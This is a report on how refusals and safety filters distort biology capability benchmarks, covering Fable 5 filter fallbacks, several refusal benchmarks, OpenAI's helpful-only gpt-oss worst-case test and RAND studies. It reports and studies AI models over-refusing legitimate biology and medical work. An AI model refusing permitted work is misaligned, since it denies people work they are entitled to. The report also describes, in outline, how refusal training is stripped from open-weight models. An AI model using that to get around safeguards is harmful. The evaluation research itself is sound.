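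Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the 1,115 refused cases with a more neutral prompt to find out whether the original wording had caused the refusals. Fable 5 refused 1,011 again and answered 104. It got 39.4% of these 104 right on its first suggestion, a higher percentage than any other model got on the full benchmark. Okonkwo and colleagues warn that the 104 cases aren't a representative sample, and they don't report how the other models did on them.

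They then looked for differences between the four collections of cases that make up RareBench, and give these refusal rates for the original prompt:

| Source of the cases | Cases | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% |

These can't be results for the original prompt. The cases add up to 1,115 and the refusals to 1,011, which are the totals for the neutral prompt. With the original prompt, only seven cases in the whole benchmark were not refused, but a rate of 48.8% would mean 42 in HMS alone.

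The mistake matters because Okonkwo and colleagues treat the type of disease as the strongest explanation for the refusals and the wording as "mostly ruled out". With the original wording, Fable 5 refused nearly everything from every source, so the type of disease explained very little. With the neutral wording, it answered about half of the HMS cases, which were mainly autoimmune diseases in adults, but only two of the 624 from RAMEDIS, which were mostly inherited metabolic disorders in children. The effect of the wording therefore seems to depend on the disease. Chance or an adjustment of the filter between the two runs could also explain some of the change, since Okonkwo and colleagues didn't repeat the original prompt.

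### The August filter update

On 6 August 2026 Anthropic introduced a narrower biology filter for Fable 5. It had rewritten the rules for what the filter should block, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and then retrained the filter on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

The update was meant for everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeats the 85% figure, but only for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The figure is therefore no reason to expect fewer refusals on a test such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

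Scores on medical exams, however, could rise considerably without any change to the model. If the update removed 85% of the MedQA refusals and Fable 5 did as well on those questions as on the others, its refusal rate would fall from 17.4% to 2.6% and its raw score would rise from 79.7% to about 94%. Okonkwo and colleagues measured refusal rates under the old filter and asked each question only once.

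Scores with fallback also changed because biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A June score and a September score for "Fable 5" may therefore combine different pairs of models. The new filter also reached Anthropic's own services before cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, so for a while two testers using different services could have measured different refusal rates on the same day.

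Testers can now separate the two models' answers more easily, though not perfectly. Anthropic's API can choose the fallback model automatically and identifies the model that wrote the response. But if a filter interrupts a streamed answer, the second model continues from Fable 5's unfinished text, so each model writes part of the answer. After a conversation falls back, later requests can also go straight to the second model for about an hour. Those responses carry no marker of a switch, so a tester who counted only the markers would credit them to Fable 5.

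### Tests of Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), refusals remained frequent on tasks related to biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI again allowed fallback, this time to Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and published some scores that count every task with fallback as a failure. It didn't publish a score of that kind for GPQA Diamond, so there is no Fable 5.1 figure to compare with the 55.56% from June.

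The largest difference was on SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks involved fallback. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% (60 tasks) with those tasks included and 10.69% (28 tasks) with all of them counted as failures. It therefore completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, a corrected score of 42%, while only 32 of the 195 tasks with fallback succeeded (16%). The tasks that triggered the filters may have been harder, or the Opus models may have been worse at them. Fable 5.1's score on this test can be correctly reported as 11%, 23% or 42%, depending on whether tasks with fallback are counted as failures, included as scored, or left out.

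Refusals were more extensive in biology. On the day Fable 5.1 was released, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, published results from 10,552 runs of the model. It refused every long task and nearly all the tasks on biosecurity and drug development. On TxBench-PP, one of the drug development tests, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks, so its score if it had answered them all could lie anywhere in a range 93 points wide. These results are consistent with the 85% reduction, because they concern the professional research that Anthropic had said it would keep blocking.

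LatchBio decided that it couldn't reliably compare the scores of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, because the two had answered different numbers of tasks of different difficulty. It compared their reasoning on individual tasks instead. In one task, several programs had found different numbers of deletions in a genome. Fable 5.1 counted only the deletions that at least two programs had found, while Opus 5 counted them all and reached a total that was much too high. Such examples suggest that Fable 5.1 is the better analyst, but LatchBio chose them to illustrate improvements, so they don't show how often it does better.

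The refusal rate also depended on the software that ran the model as an agent. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with a program called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. It refused more with Pi on every benchmark that LatchBio tried, whereas Opus 5 had refused more with Claude Code on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. The software may matter because Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and different programs give it different material to read.

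The timing of the refusals supports this explanation. On the biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests that the filter reacted to the request itself. On the other tests, most came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a type of data file common in cell biology. The filter may have reacted to the data in an otherwise acceptable task.

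### Anthropic's own tables and Fable 5.2

Anthropic's published results for Fable 5.1 use more than one scoring rule. The main table of *Made with Fable 5.1* counts blocked tasks as zero for both Fable models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks. On the other tests, an Opus model completed the blocked tasks, which Anthropic notes probably lowers the scores of both Fable models. Fable 5 scored 17.1% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, but part of that gain could come from the difference in scoring rules.

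Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the newest version, on 9 November 2026 together with Mythos 5.2. The two again share one underlying model, and Fable keeps its strong biology filters, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, but gives no separate figure for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that many flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5 and that API customers must still set up this fallback themselves.

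Anthropic gives the same model's score under both sets of safeguards for one scientific test, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which measures scientific research by agents. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point difference is too small to interpret, since Anthropic reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points on this test for the previous models. The safeguards would probably make a much larger difference on the protein design test, but Anthropic gives only Mythos 5.2's score for it, 85.1%.

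## Which biology requests are refused, and by which safeguard

Fable 5's filters blocked ordinary medical exam questions along with dangerous requests. Three benchmarks published in 2026 measure how often different companies' models refuse hazardous and legitimate requests. In all three, some models refused many legitimate ones. Refusals of ordinary questions, hazardous ones or both can therefore lower a biology score.

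### Research tasks with real and apparent hazards

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. The 61 Routine tasks come from published research but often contain words that sound dangerous. In one, the user requests small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, a request that resembles work on antivenoms. The 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional and hide a hazard in the attached data. In one, the user wants to produce a protein, and only an analysis of the data shows that the protein is toxic.

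Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks, which are legitimate work, and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks, which are disguised hazards. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the Routine tasks. Combinations that refused more Routine tasks also tended to refuse more Red-Team tasks (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the safeguards reacted mostly to the wording of a request.

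The benchmark's design partly explains this result. The specialists kept obvious warning words out of the Red-Team tasks, while the Routine tasks are full of them. A filter that reacts to wording would do better against an attacker who asked openly, so the figures don't show that safeguards miss most dangerous requests. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that the Routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and that a cautious developer might want to refuse some of them.

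The benchmark's makers also have a stake in the question. LatchBio, which built it with the company American Wetware, has biologists as customers, and its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* says current safeguards "disrupt legitimate work". Only two of the 107 tasks are public, so outsiders can't judge how harmless the rest of the Routine set is.

Even so, many biology benchmarks consist largely of this kind of work, and a model that refused 74% of the questions on one would have a raw score of at most 26%.

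On the Red-Team tasks, inability can also be mistaken for willingness to help, the reverse of the usual problem, in which refusal is mistaken for inability. An agent that helps to produce the toxic protein may have recognised it and gone ahead, or it may have been unable to read the file. In the second case, its low refusal rate reflects weak biology skills.

### Short questions on either side of the line

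SecureBio's BioTIER tests direct questions instead of agent tasks. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe two sets of prompts written by 15 specialists:

- The refuse set has 398 prompts. Of these, 249 cover the most dangerous subjects, which models should refuse to discuss with general users. The other 149 cover dual-use research, which SecureBio would open to verified scientists.
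- The permit set has 144 harmless prompts. Of these, 60 concern subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as epidemiology or the history of bioweapons policy, and 84 concern ordinary biology.

SecureBio ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. On the refuse set, which contains dangerous questions, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the permit set, which contains harmless questions, most models answered more than 98% of the prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of any model.

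Marshall and colleagues argue that such models are too strict near the boundary, not across biology in general. Their breakdown mostly supports this. Of the permit prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 near the boundary (38%) and ten of the 84 on ordinary biology (12%), each in at least seven of the ten runs. But refusing 12% of ordinary biology prompts is still a noticeable loss, and those ten included three of the six prompts on protein engineering.

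They also conclude that refusing harmless questions is a problem for only a minority of models. This probably holds for short questions but not for research tasks. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of the permit set, yet it refused more than 40% of the Routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. The permit prompts are mostly brief and conceptual, whereas the Routine tasks require detailed methods and come with data. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.5 only on short questions would badly underestimate how much of an agentic benchmark it would refuse.

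### Why the overall refusal rate misranks models

*RefusalBench*, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, has 47 groups of three prompts that describe the same protein design task with different targets. The benign version names a harmless human protein, the borderline version names a protein from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use version names a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Because the task stays the same within a group, a difference in refusals should come from the target.

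Comparing refusal rates across these groups shows how well a model distinguishes hazardous prompts from benign ones. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, is the refusal rate on hazardous prompts minus the rate on benign ones. Suppose a model refuses nine of ten hazardous prompts and eight of ten benign ones. Its overall refusal rate is 85%, but its J is only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Another model that refuses seven of the hazardous prompts and none of the benign ones has an overall rate of 35% and a J of 0.7. J is zero for a model that refuses everything or nothing.

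*RefusalBench* reports results for 19 models, including these six. The overall rate covers all three versions of each prompt, but J uses only the benign and dual-use versions.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign | Dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
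| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but it refused prompts with harmless and hazardous targets at almost the same rate. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by overall rate and first by J. The increase in overall rate from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 came mostly from refusing more prompts with harmless targets, which made up 21 of the 23 prompts that only 4.7 refused. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt.

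J gives equal weight to refusing a harmless request and answering a hazardous one, so someone worried mainly about misuse might prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which answered none of the dual-use prompts, to Grok 4.20. J also depends on which prompts count as hazardous. The dual-use prompts describe plausible research, such as a drug that binds to a toxin, so a model that answers them isn't necessarily unsafe. *RefusalBench* has a separate set of 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the attempts on those. Its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 when that set replaces the dual-use prompts as the hazardous one.

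A high J has a drawback for measuring capability: the better a safeguard picks out hazardous questions, the more the refusal-corrected score reflects only ordinary biology. On a test with 50 dual-use and 50 benign questions, the refusal rates in the table imply that Claude Opus 4.6 would answer about 33 benign questions and no dual-use ones, so its corrected score would contain no direct evidence about the dual-use half. Grok 4.20 would answer about 48 benign questions and nine dual-use ones. Kimi K2.6 would answer only about six questions, two of them dual-use.

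Refusals depend on the type of task as well as the target. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. GPT-5.5 showed a different pattern, refusing 97% of requests to write analysis scripts across all targets, compared with 57% of requests to predict a structure. Refusals would therefore lower GPT-5.5's score more on a benchmark heavy on programming than on one about protein structures, even if the model were equally good at both.

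Kimi K2.6's results show the risk of relying on any one of these tests. The model refused nearly everything in RefusalBench in May 2026, but in June it refused less than 30% of BioTIER's refuse set and answered about 98% or more of the permit set. Neither study explains the difference. The prompts were different, and Applied Scientific Intelligence reached the model through an intermediary service that may have had its own filter.

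### How often the filter refuses and how often the model does

Wintermute and colleagues used the log of each run to distinguish refusals by API filters from refusals by the agent itself. API filters leave a recognisable trace, such as a fixed phrase or a status code. If a run had no such trace, a judge model was used to classify the whole log by whether the agent had declined.

In most of the combinations tested, API filters caused more refusals than the models did. On the Routine tasks, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts and the model itself refused 4%. The 4% understates how often the model refused, because only 60% of attempts reached it. It refused about 7% of those (4 ÷ 60).

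Nobody knows what GPT-5.5 would have done with the blocked attempts, so its refusal rate without OpenAI's filter could have been anywhere from 4% to 44%. The rate would have been about 7% if the model had treated the blocked attempts like the others, but the filter presumably blocked the ones that looked most dangerous.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether to accept each task, without carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13% when they had to do the work. The researchers take this as an early sign that reasoning helps models find hidden hazards. However, GPT-5.5's refusals of Routine tasks also rose, from 4% to 20% in one such test, so much of the change may be general caution. The question also included a warning that a task might raise a biosecurity concern.

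For Anthropic's models, the evidence also points to filters. In *RefusalBench*, every refusal from an Anthropic model on the 15 openly harmful prompts came back as a filter block. The refusal rates of two Claude models also varied by less than seven percentage points across four sets of standing instructions. By contrast, Amazon's Nova Pro went from 0% to 86.7% when the instructions told it to refuse doubtful requests, as one would expect if the model itself was deciding. *RefusalBench* recorded "safety policy" as the reason for 99.8% of the Anthropic models' 2,223 refusals, but this is weaker evidence because the paper gave this label automatically to responses that a filter had blocked.

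Filters can also hide refusals that the model would have made anyway. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of BioTIER's refuse set, and none of those refusals came from an API filter. When SecureBio repeated the test on 2 July, the rate was 73.5%, and almost all the refusals came from the API. SecureBio attributes the increase to new API safeguards. Unless Google had also changed the model, the model would probably still have refused nearly half of the prompts with the filter off, but someone who saw only the July log might conclude that Google had barely trained it to refuse.

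The new filter changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the permit set, which contains harmless questions, by at most about two points. A provider can therefore block more of the dangerous requests without blocking many more short, harmless ones. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the refuse set fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 95%.

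### LatchBio's test of Grok 4.6

xAI's Grok 4.6 may be an exception to the pattern in BioSecBench-Refusal. LatchBio reports that it was the only model tested to both refuse more than half of the Red-Team tasks and answer more than half of the Routine ones, and that it did so with every agent program LatchBio tried. Nearly all the refusals came from the model itself, and they often depended on what the user wanted to make. For example, Grok 4.6 helped with work to neutralise a toxin but refused to redesign one. It also recognised a virus in a mislabelled file.

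LatchBio then looked for mistaken refusals on its other biology benchmarks, which cover subjects such as drug development and gene activity in single cells. It found none, so refusals are unlikely to have lowered Grok 4.6's scores, which were comparable to those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is encouraging, but it is one firm's test on a benchmark that the same firm helped to build. More than half is also a low threshold, because a model could meet it while helping with four in ten disguised hazards and refusing four in ten legitimate tasks. LatchBio compared Grok 4.6 with other companies' models and not with a version of Grok 4.6 that doesn't refuse, so the test can't rule out that safety training reduced the model's ability. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did clearly worse on the refusal benchmark, so the result applies only to the version that xAI was offering at the time. xAI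 has publicised the finding on its website, which adds no independent evidence. A second laboratory could test the claim by running the same version on hazardous and ordinary tasks that neither LatchBio nor xAI chose.

### What an evaluator can do about each kind of refusal

If an API filter caused the refusals, the provider can switch it off for the test without changing the model, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5. The new score then applies to the same parameters that the public uses. Switching off the filter would do almost nothing for Grok 4.6, because its refusals come from the model itself. To test it without refusals, the evaluator needs a helpful-only version, which has different parameters and might therefore contain slightly different knowledge.

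An evaluator can't tell which kind of access to request from a published refusal rate that combines filter blocks with the model's own refusals. Liu and colleagues' refusal rates on ABC-Bench combine the two, so it is unclear whether switching off the filters would have been enough to get scores for the models that refused all of Screening Evasion. Even a log that separates the two records only the safeguard that acted first. An evaluator can sensibly start by switching off the filter, repeating the test and counting the refusals that remain. If few remain, a helpful-only version of the model would add little.

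The two kinds of refusal also differ as evidence of ability, although both would score zero on a raw count. A request blocked by a filter is no evidence about the model either way. But an agent that analyses an unlabelled protein file, identifies a toxin and then declines to continue has demonstrated part of the skill that the evaluator wanted to measure.

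## Open-weight models tested with refusals removed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model's parameters can make a helpful-only version of it, whereas an evaluator who wants a helpful-only version of a closed model, whose parameters are secret, has to ask the developer. An open-weight model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a determined misuser could do with it, and the biology score without refusals matters more. In 2025 OpenAI measured that score for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. In 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, tested newer open-weight models alongside closed ones, but two of the strongest closed models refused so many tasks that the two groups are hard to compare.

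### Why the refusal rate says little

When someone else runs a copy of an open-weight model, the developer can't enforce a filter, watch for misuse or ban the user. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls the safeguards on these models "effectively meaningless". The model's refusal training comes with the download, but Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in an October 2026 interview with RAND that removing such safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

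The refusal rate still describes what people get from an unmodified copy, and some developers have used it to judge the risk of a release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples, and object that this tests only the released version, not the versions an attacker could make from it.

Testing suited to open-weight models is still rare. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four practices for evaluating the particular risks of these models. They reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026 and found that only one had been evaluated using all four practices, while most had been evaluated using none.

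### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested a nearly final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two gpt-oss models. They compared these versions:

- the original, with its refusal training
- a helpful-only version, which refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts
- a biology-trained version, which also had extra training on biology problems and on using a web browser

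OpenAI made the helpful-only version without lowering its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, so removing the refusals doesn't seem to have damaged the model's knowledge.

The main results come from four biology tests. Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Biorisk Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print. ProtocolQA tests whether the model can find errors in laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench tests a similar skill on 52 unpublished protocols that scientists had used, so the model can't have memorised them.

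For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Refusals by the original gpt-oss | Biology-trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Biology-trained gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | nearly all questions | lower | no clear difference from any of the three |
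| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | few | one point higher | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | few | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | few | lower | clearly above all three |

Refusals mattered on only one of the four tests, Gryphon Free Response, which has openly dangerous questions. The original gpt-oss scored zero on it because it refused, while the biology-trained version scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. The original answered nearly everything on the other three tests, so its raw scores there were already a fair measure of its ability.

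The biology-trained version scored below human experts on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had built a set of training problems for that skill. The expert baseline was 54%.

SecureBio helped run four more tests, which it later used on GPT-5.5 with more questions in some of them. Wallace and colleagues found that, averaged over these tests, the worst-case versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Two of the tests had only 101 and 70 questions, so part of the lead over DeepSeek could be chance. The results are a little less reassuring than those of OpenAI's own tests, where o3 was ahead on three out of four.

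### Separating refusal removal from browsing and training

The biology-trained version no longer refused, had practised on biology problems, and could search the web more effectively than the original. Any of these changes could explain a higher score. The cause matters because many people could remove the refusals, but for the full biology training Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker with specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

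They attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, which implies that the expensive part of the process added the least.

Their cybersecurity experiment supports this. The original gpt-oss never refused a question on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much, because the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. That left the extra training as the main possible source of improvement, and it raised the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The comparison with biology isn't perfect. The model failed many cybersecurity tasks because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily, so extra training might help more in biology. But the experiment shows that further training on a subject need not add much to a model that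 has already had extensive general training.

Splitting the gain into exact shares is harder than it sounds, because the parts interact. Suppose the original refuses every question on a test, and the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Helpful-only | 20% | 32% |
| Biology-trained | 23% | 36% |

If we remove refusals first, the score rises by 20 points, and adding the browser raises it by another 12. If we add the browser first, the score doesn't change because the model still refuses everything, and removing refusals then adds all 32 points. Biology training then adds four points in either case. An evaluator should therefore report the score of each version with and without browsing.

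For most misusers, the helpful-only version with browsing is the most realistic of these. But a score with browsing measures the model together with whatever it found online. Wallace and colleagues blocked some websites during ProtocolQA to keep models from looking up the answers.

They also tried having the model answer each multiple-choice question several times and taking the most common answer. This didn't raise its scores.

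Removing refusals also let OpenAI test whether filtering the training data had reduced gpt-oss's knowledge of biology. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology from the training text and cut several biology datasets by about half. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues removed refusals in the same way from o4-mini, which hadn't had the same cut and was about as good as gpt-oss on general tests. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the cut had apparently made little difference. This would have been hard to see on Gryphon Free Response if both models had still been refusing.

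### The decision to release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology, even after this training. OpenAI also asked whether releasing the model would advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models in general. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

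OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and tools but didn't do the same for the other open-weight models in the comparison, so Wallace and colleagues underestimated what those models could do in the worst case. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because equal treatment would probably have narrowed any lead gpt-oss had. TroubleshootingBench is the main exception to the claim that the other open-weight models had already caught up, since even the original gpt-oss clearly outscored them there.

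A more serious objection is that every developer could use the same argument. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, no single release looks important, but a series of small improvements could reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also looking at absolute risk. They expect that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

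Their worst-case estimate could also be too low. An attacker might have more varied training data or better software for running the model as an agent, and the model's parameters will still be available when better methods exist.

### Newer open-weight models

Open-weight models have improved since then. On ABC-Bench, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 beat the median human expert on all three tasks while refusing almost nothing. But the newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, ranked very low on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of research-level computational biology. Even GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 28.7% of the problems on that test. CBS News reports that Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model is still behind the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the company was describing general ability.

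These results don't replace a worst-case test like OpenAI's. If a model seldom refuses, its answers may already reflect most of its knowledge, but browsing or further training could still make it more capable.

### RAND's two studies

On 5 July 2026, *Five Things* summarised *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a report RAND had published in June. In her October interview with RAND, Guerra described "a recent study" of open-weight models. She co-wrote the June report, so readers could easily assume she meant that one.

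In an interview, Guerra described a study in which researchers tampered with open-weight models to remove their safeguards. She said the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, but the interview doesn't name the models or give any scores. She probably wasn't describing the June report, which gives figures for four closed models and three open-weight ones. Lee and colleagues tested those models unmodified and didn't try to get past any refusals.

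Lee and colleagues tested whether AI agents could help people use specialised biology software. In the first part, the agents had to choose a suitable program for a task. Of the questions, 32 were about what programs do in general and 29 described a biological design project with some potential for harm. Each agent answered every question three times as multiple choice with 53 options and three times in open form.

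In the second part, the agents had to operate two programs, EVEscape and ESM3. EVEscape predicts how mutations help a virus evade antibodies, and the agents had to use it to reproduce calculations from a published paper. ESM3 designs proteins. The agents had two target proteins for each program and made ten attempts at each of several levels of guidance.

| Task | Closed models | Open-weight models |
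|---|---|---|
| Choosing software, general questions | Six of the seven models scored above 80% on multiple choice; refusals lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score | No appreciable difference from the closed models |
| Choosing software, design projects | Lower scores, with many refusals | Lower scores, with few refusals |
| EVEscape, Lassa virus protein | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused or were blocked every time | Generally able to do the task, with some errors |
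| EVEscape, influenza protein | Claude Opus 4.7 had no usable result; GPT-5.5 completed several attempts | Generally able to do the task, with some errors |
| ESM3, fluorescent protein | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well | Competitive with the closed models |
| ESM3, influenza protein | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused or were blocked | Mixed results |

The other closed model was Grok 4.3, and the open-weight models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Many scores on the design-project questions were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals explain only part of that drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse on them. These questions were a separate set and may have been harder.

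Like the refusal rates on ABC-Bench, Lee and colleagues' figures combine model refusals with API filter blocks.

### Why open-weight models can look stronger than they are

*Five Things* calls GLM-5.1 the most successful model at RAND's tasks. That may fairly describe what the agents completed, but it isn't evidence that GLM-5.1 is more capable than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Lee and colleagues expected those two to be among the most capable models in the study but say they couldn't test them adequately on EVEscape. *Five Things* mentions only Claude's refusals, which could lead readers to think that GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5.5 in a fair comparison.

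Refusals can greatly distort comparisons of measured capability. In an invented example, a closed model refuses 70 of 100 tasks and completes 27 of the other 30, while an open-weight model attempts all 100 and completes 60.

| | Tasks refused | Raw score | Refusal-corrected score | Possible full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 70 | 27% | 90% | 27% to 97% |
| Open-weight model | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

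The open-weight model is far ahead on raw scores, but if the closed model could have completed 50 of the 70 tasks it refused, its full score would be 77% and it would rank higher. The corrected scores don't establish which model ranks higher either. Leaving the closed model out of the table because it refused too much doesn't help, since the open-weight model then comes first only for lack of a competitor.

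RAND's fluorescent protein task comes closest to a fair comparison, because the closed models mostly did not refuse it. The open-weight models did about as well, but the task tested only basic operation of the software, and Lee and colleagues warn that it was too easy to reveal a gap in design ability between the two groups. Some of the differences it did show came from simple mistakes. Grok 4.3, for example, often abandoned the task because of a false assumption that the computer couldn't run ESM3, which a human user could have corrected in one message. RAND's results therefore don't settle the comparison, since two of the strongest closed models were largely missing from the riskier tasks and the harmless one left little room for them to outperform the open-weight models.

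Raw scores reflect what a user gets. Someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards will get more from a weaker model that answers, and this applies to legitimate users too. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, turned to open-weight models while investigating an attack on its servers because the safeguards on Claude models had blocked part of the work.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows that comparisons with a closed model depend heavily on which version of that model is used. OpenAI's released models score about 0% on Gryphon Free Response because they always refuse, so the biology-trained gpt-oss would look far more capable than they are. Wallace and colleagues instead compared it with the helpful-only version of o3, which scored higher than gpt-oss.

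## Studies of novices who meet refusals while using AI

When a model refuses a benchmark question, the attempt ends with a score of zero. A person who gets the same refusal can look the answer up, ask a different model or give up. Studies of uplift therefore measure a model's safeguards and ability together, and the effect of refusals is hard to separate out afterwards because they don't show up as blank answers. Two studies from February 2026 compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. One found a large benefit on computer-based tasks, and the other found little benefit in a laboratory. Neither reports how often the models refused participants' requests.

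### How refusals change measured uplift

Suppose novices with only the internet complete a share *c* of their tasks, and novices whose models always answer complete a share *t*. A third group uses models that refuse to help on a share *r* of the tasks, and on those tasks it does only as well as the internet group. The third group completes (1 − *r*)*t* + *rc* of its tasks, so its lead over the internet group is (1 − *r*)(*t* − *c*).

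With *c* = 5%, *t* = 20% and *r* = 40%, the AI group completes 14% of its tasks. Its lead over the other group falls from 15 percentage points to 9, and the ratio of their completion rates falls from 4 to 2.8. A model that refused everything would show no uplift, and neither would a model that knew nothing useful.

The formula leaves out lost time. Novices who spend an hour on a model that refuses to answer have an hour less to search the web, so they may do worse than the internet group. Measured uplift could then be negative even if the model is capable.

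Access to several models has the opposite effect, because only the requests that every model refuses go unanswered. If three models independently refuse 50%, 40% and 20% of requests, all three refuse only 4%. If their refusals overlap as much as possible, all three refuse 20%. The true figure is probably in between, since safeguards tend to react to the same subjects. In both cases the novice's access depends heavily on the most permissive model. If that model is also weaker, switching to it recovers only part of the lost help, as with fallback.

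### Fifty-seven novices and eight benchmarks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English and film, answered questions from six static benchmarks over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical or scientific background and could program in Python. Each typically did one long coding task, either with or without AI.

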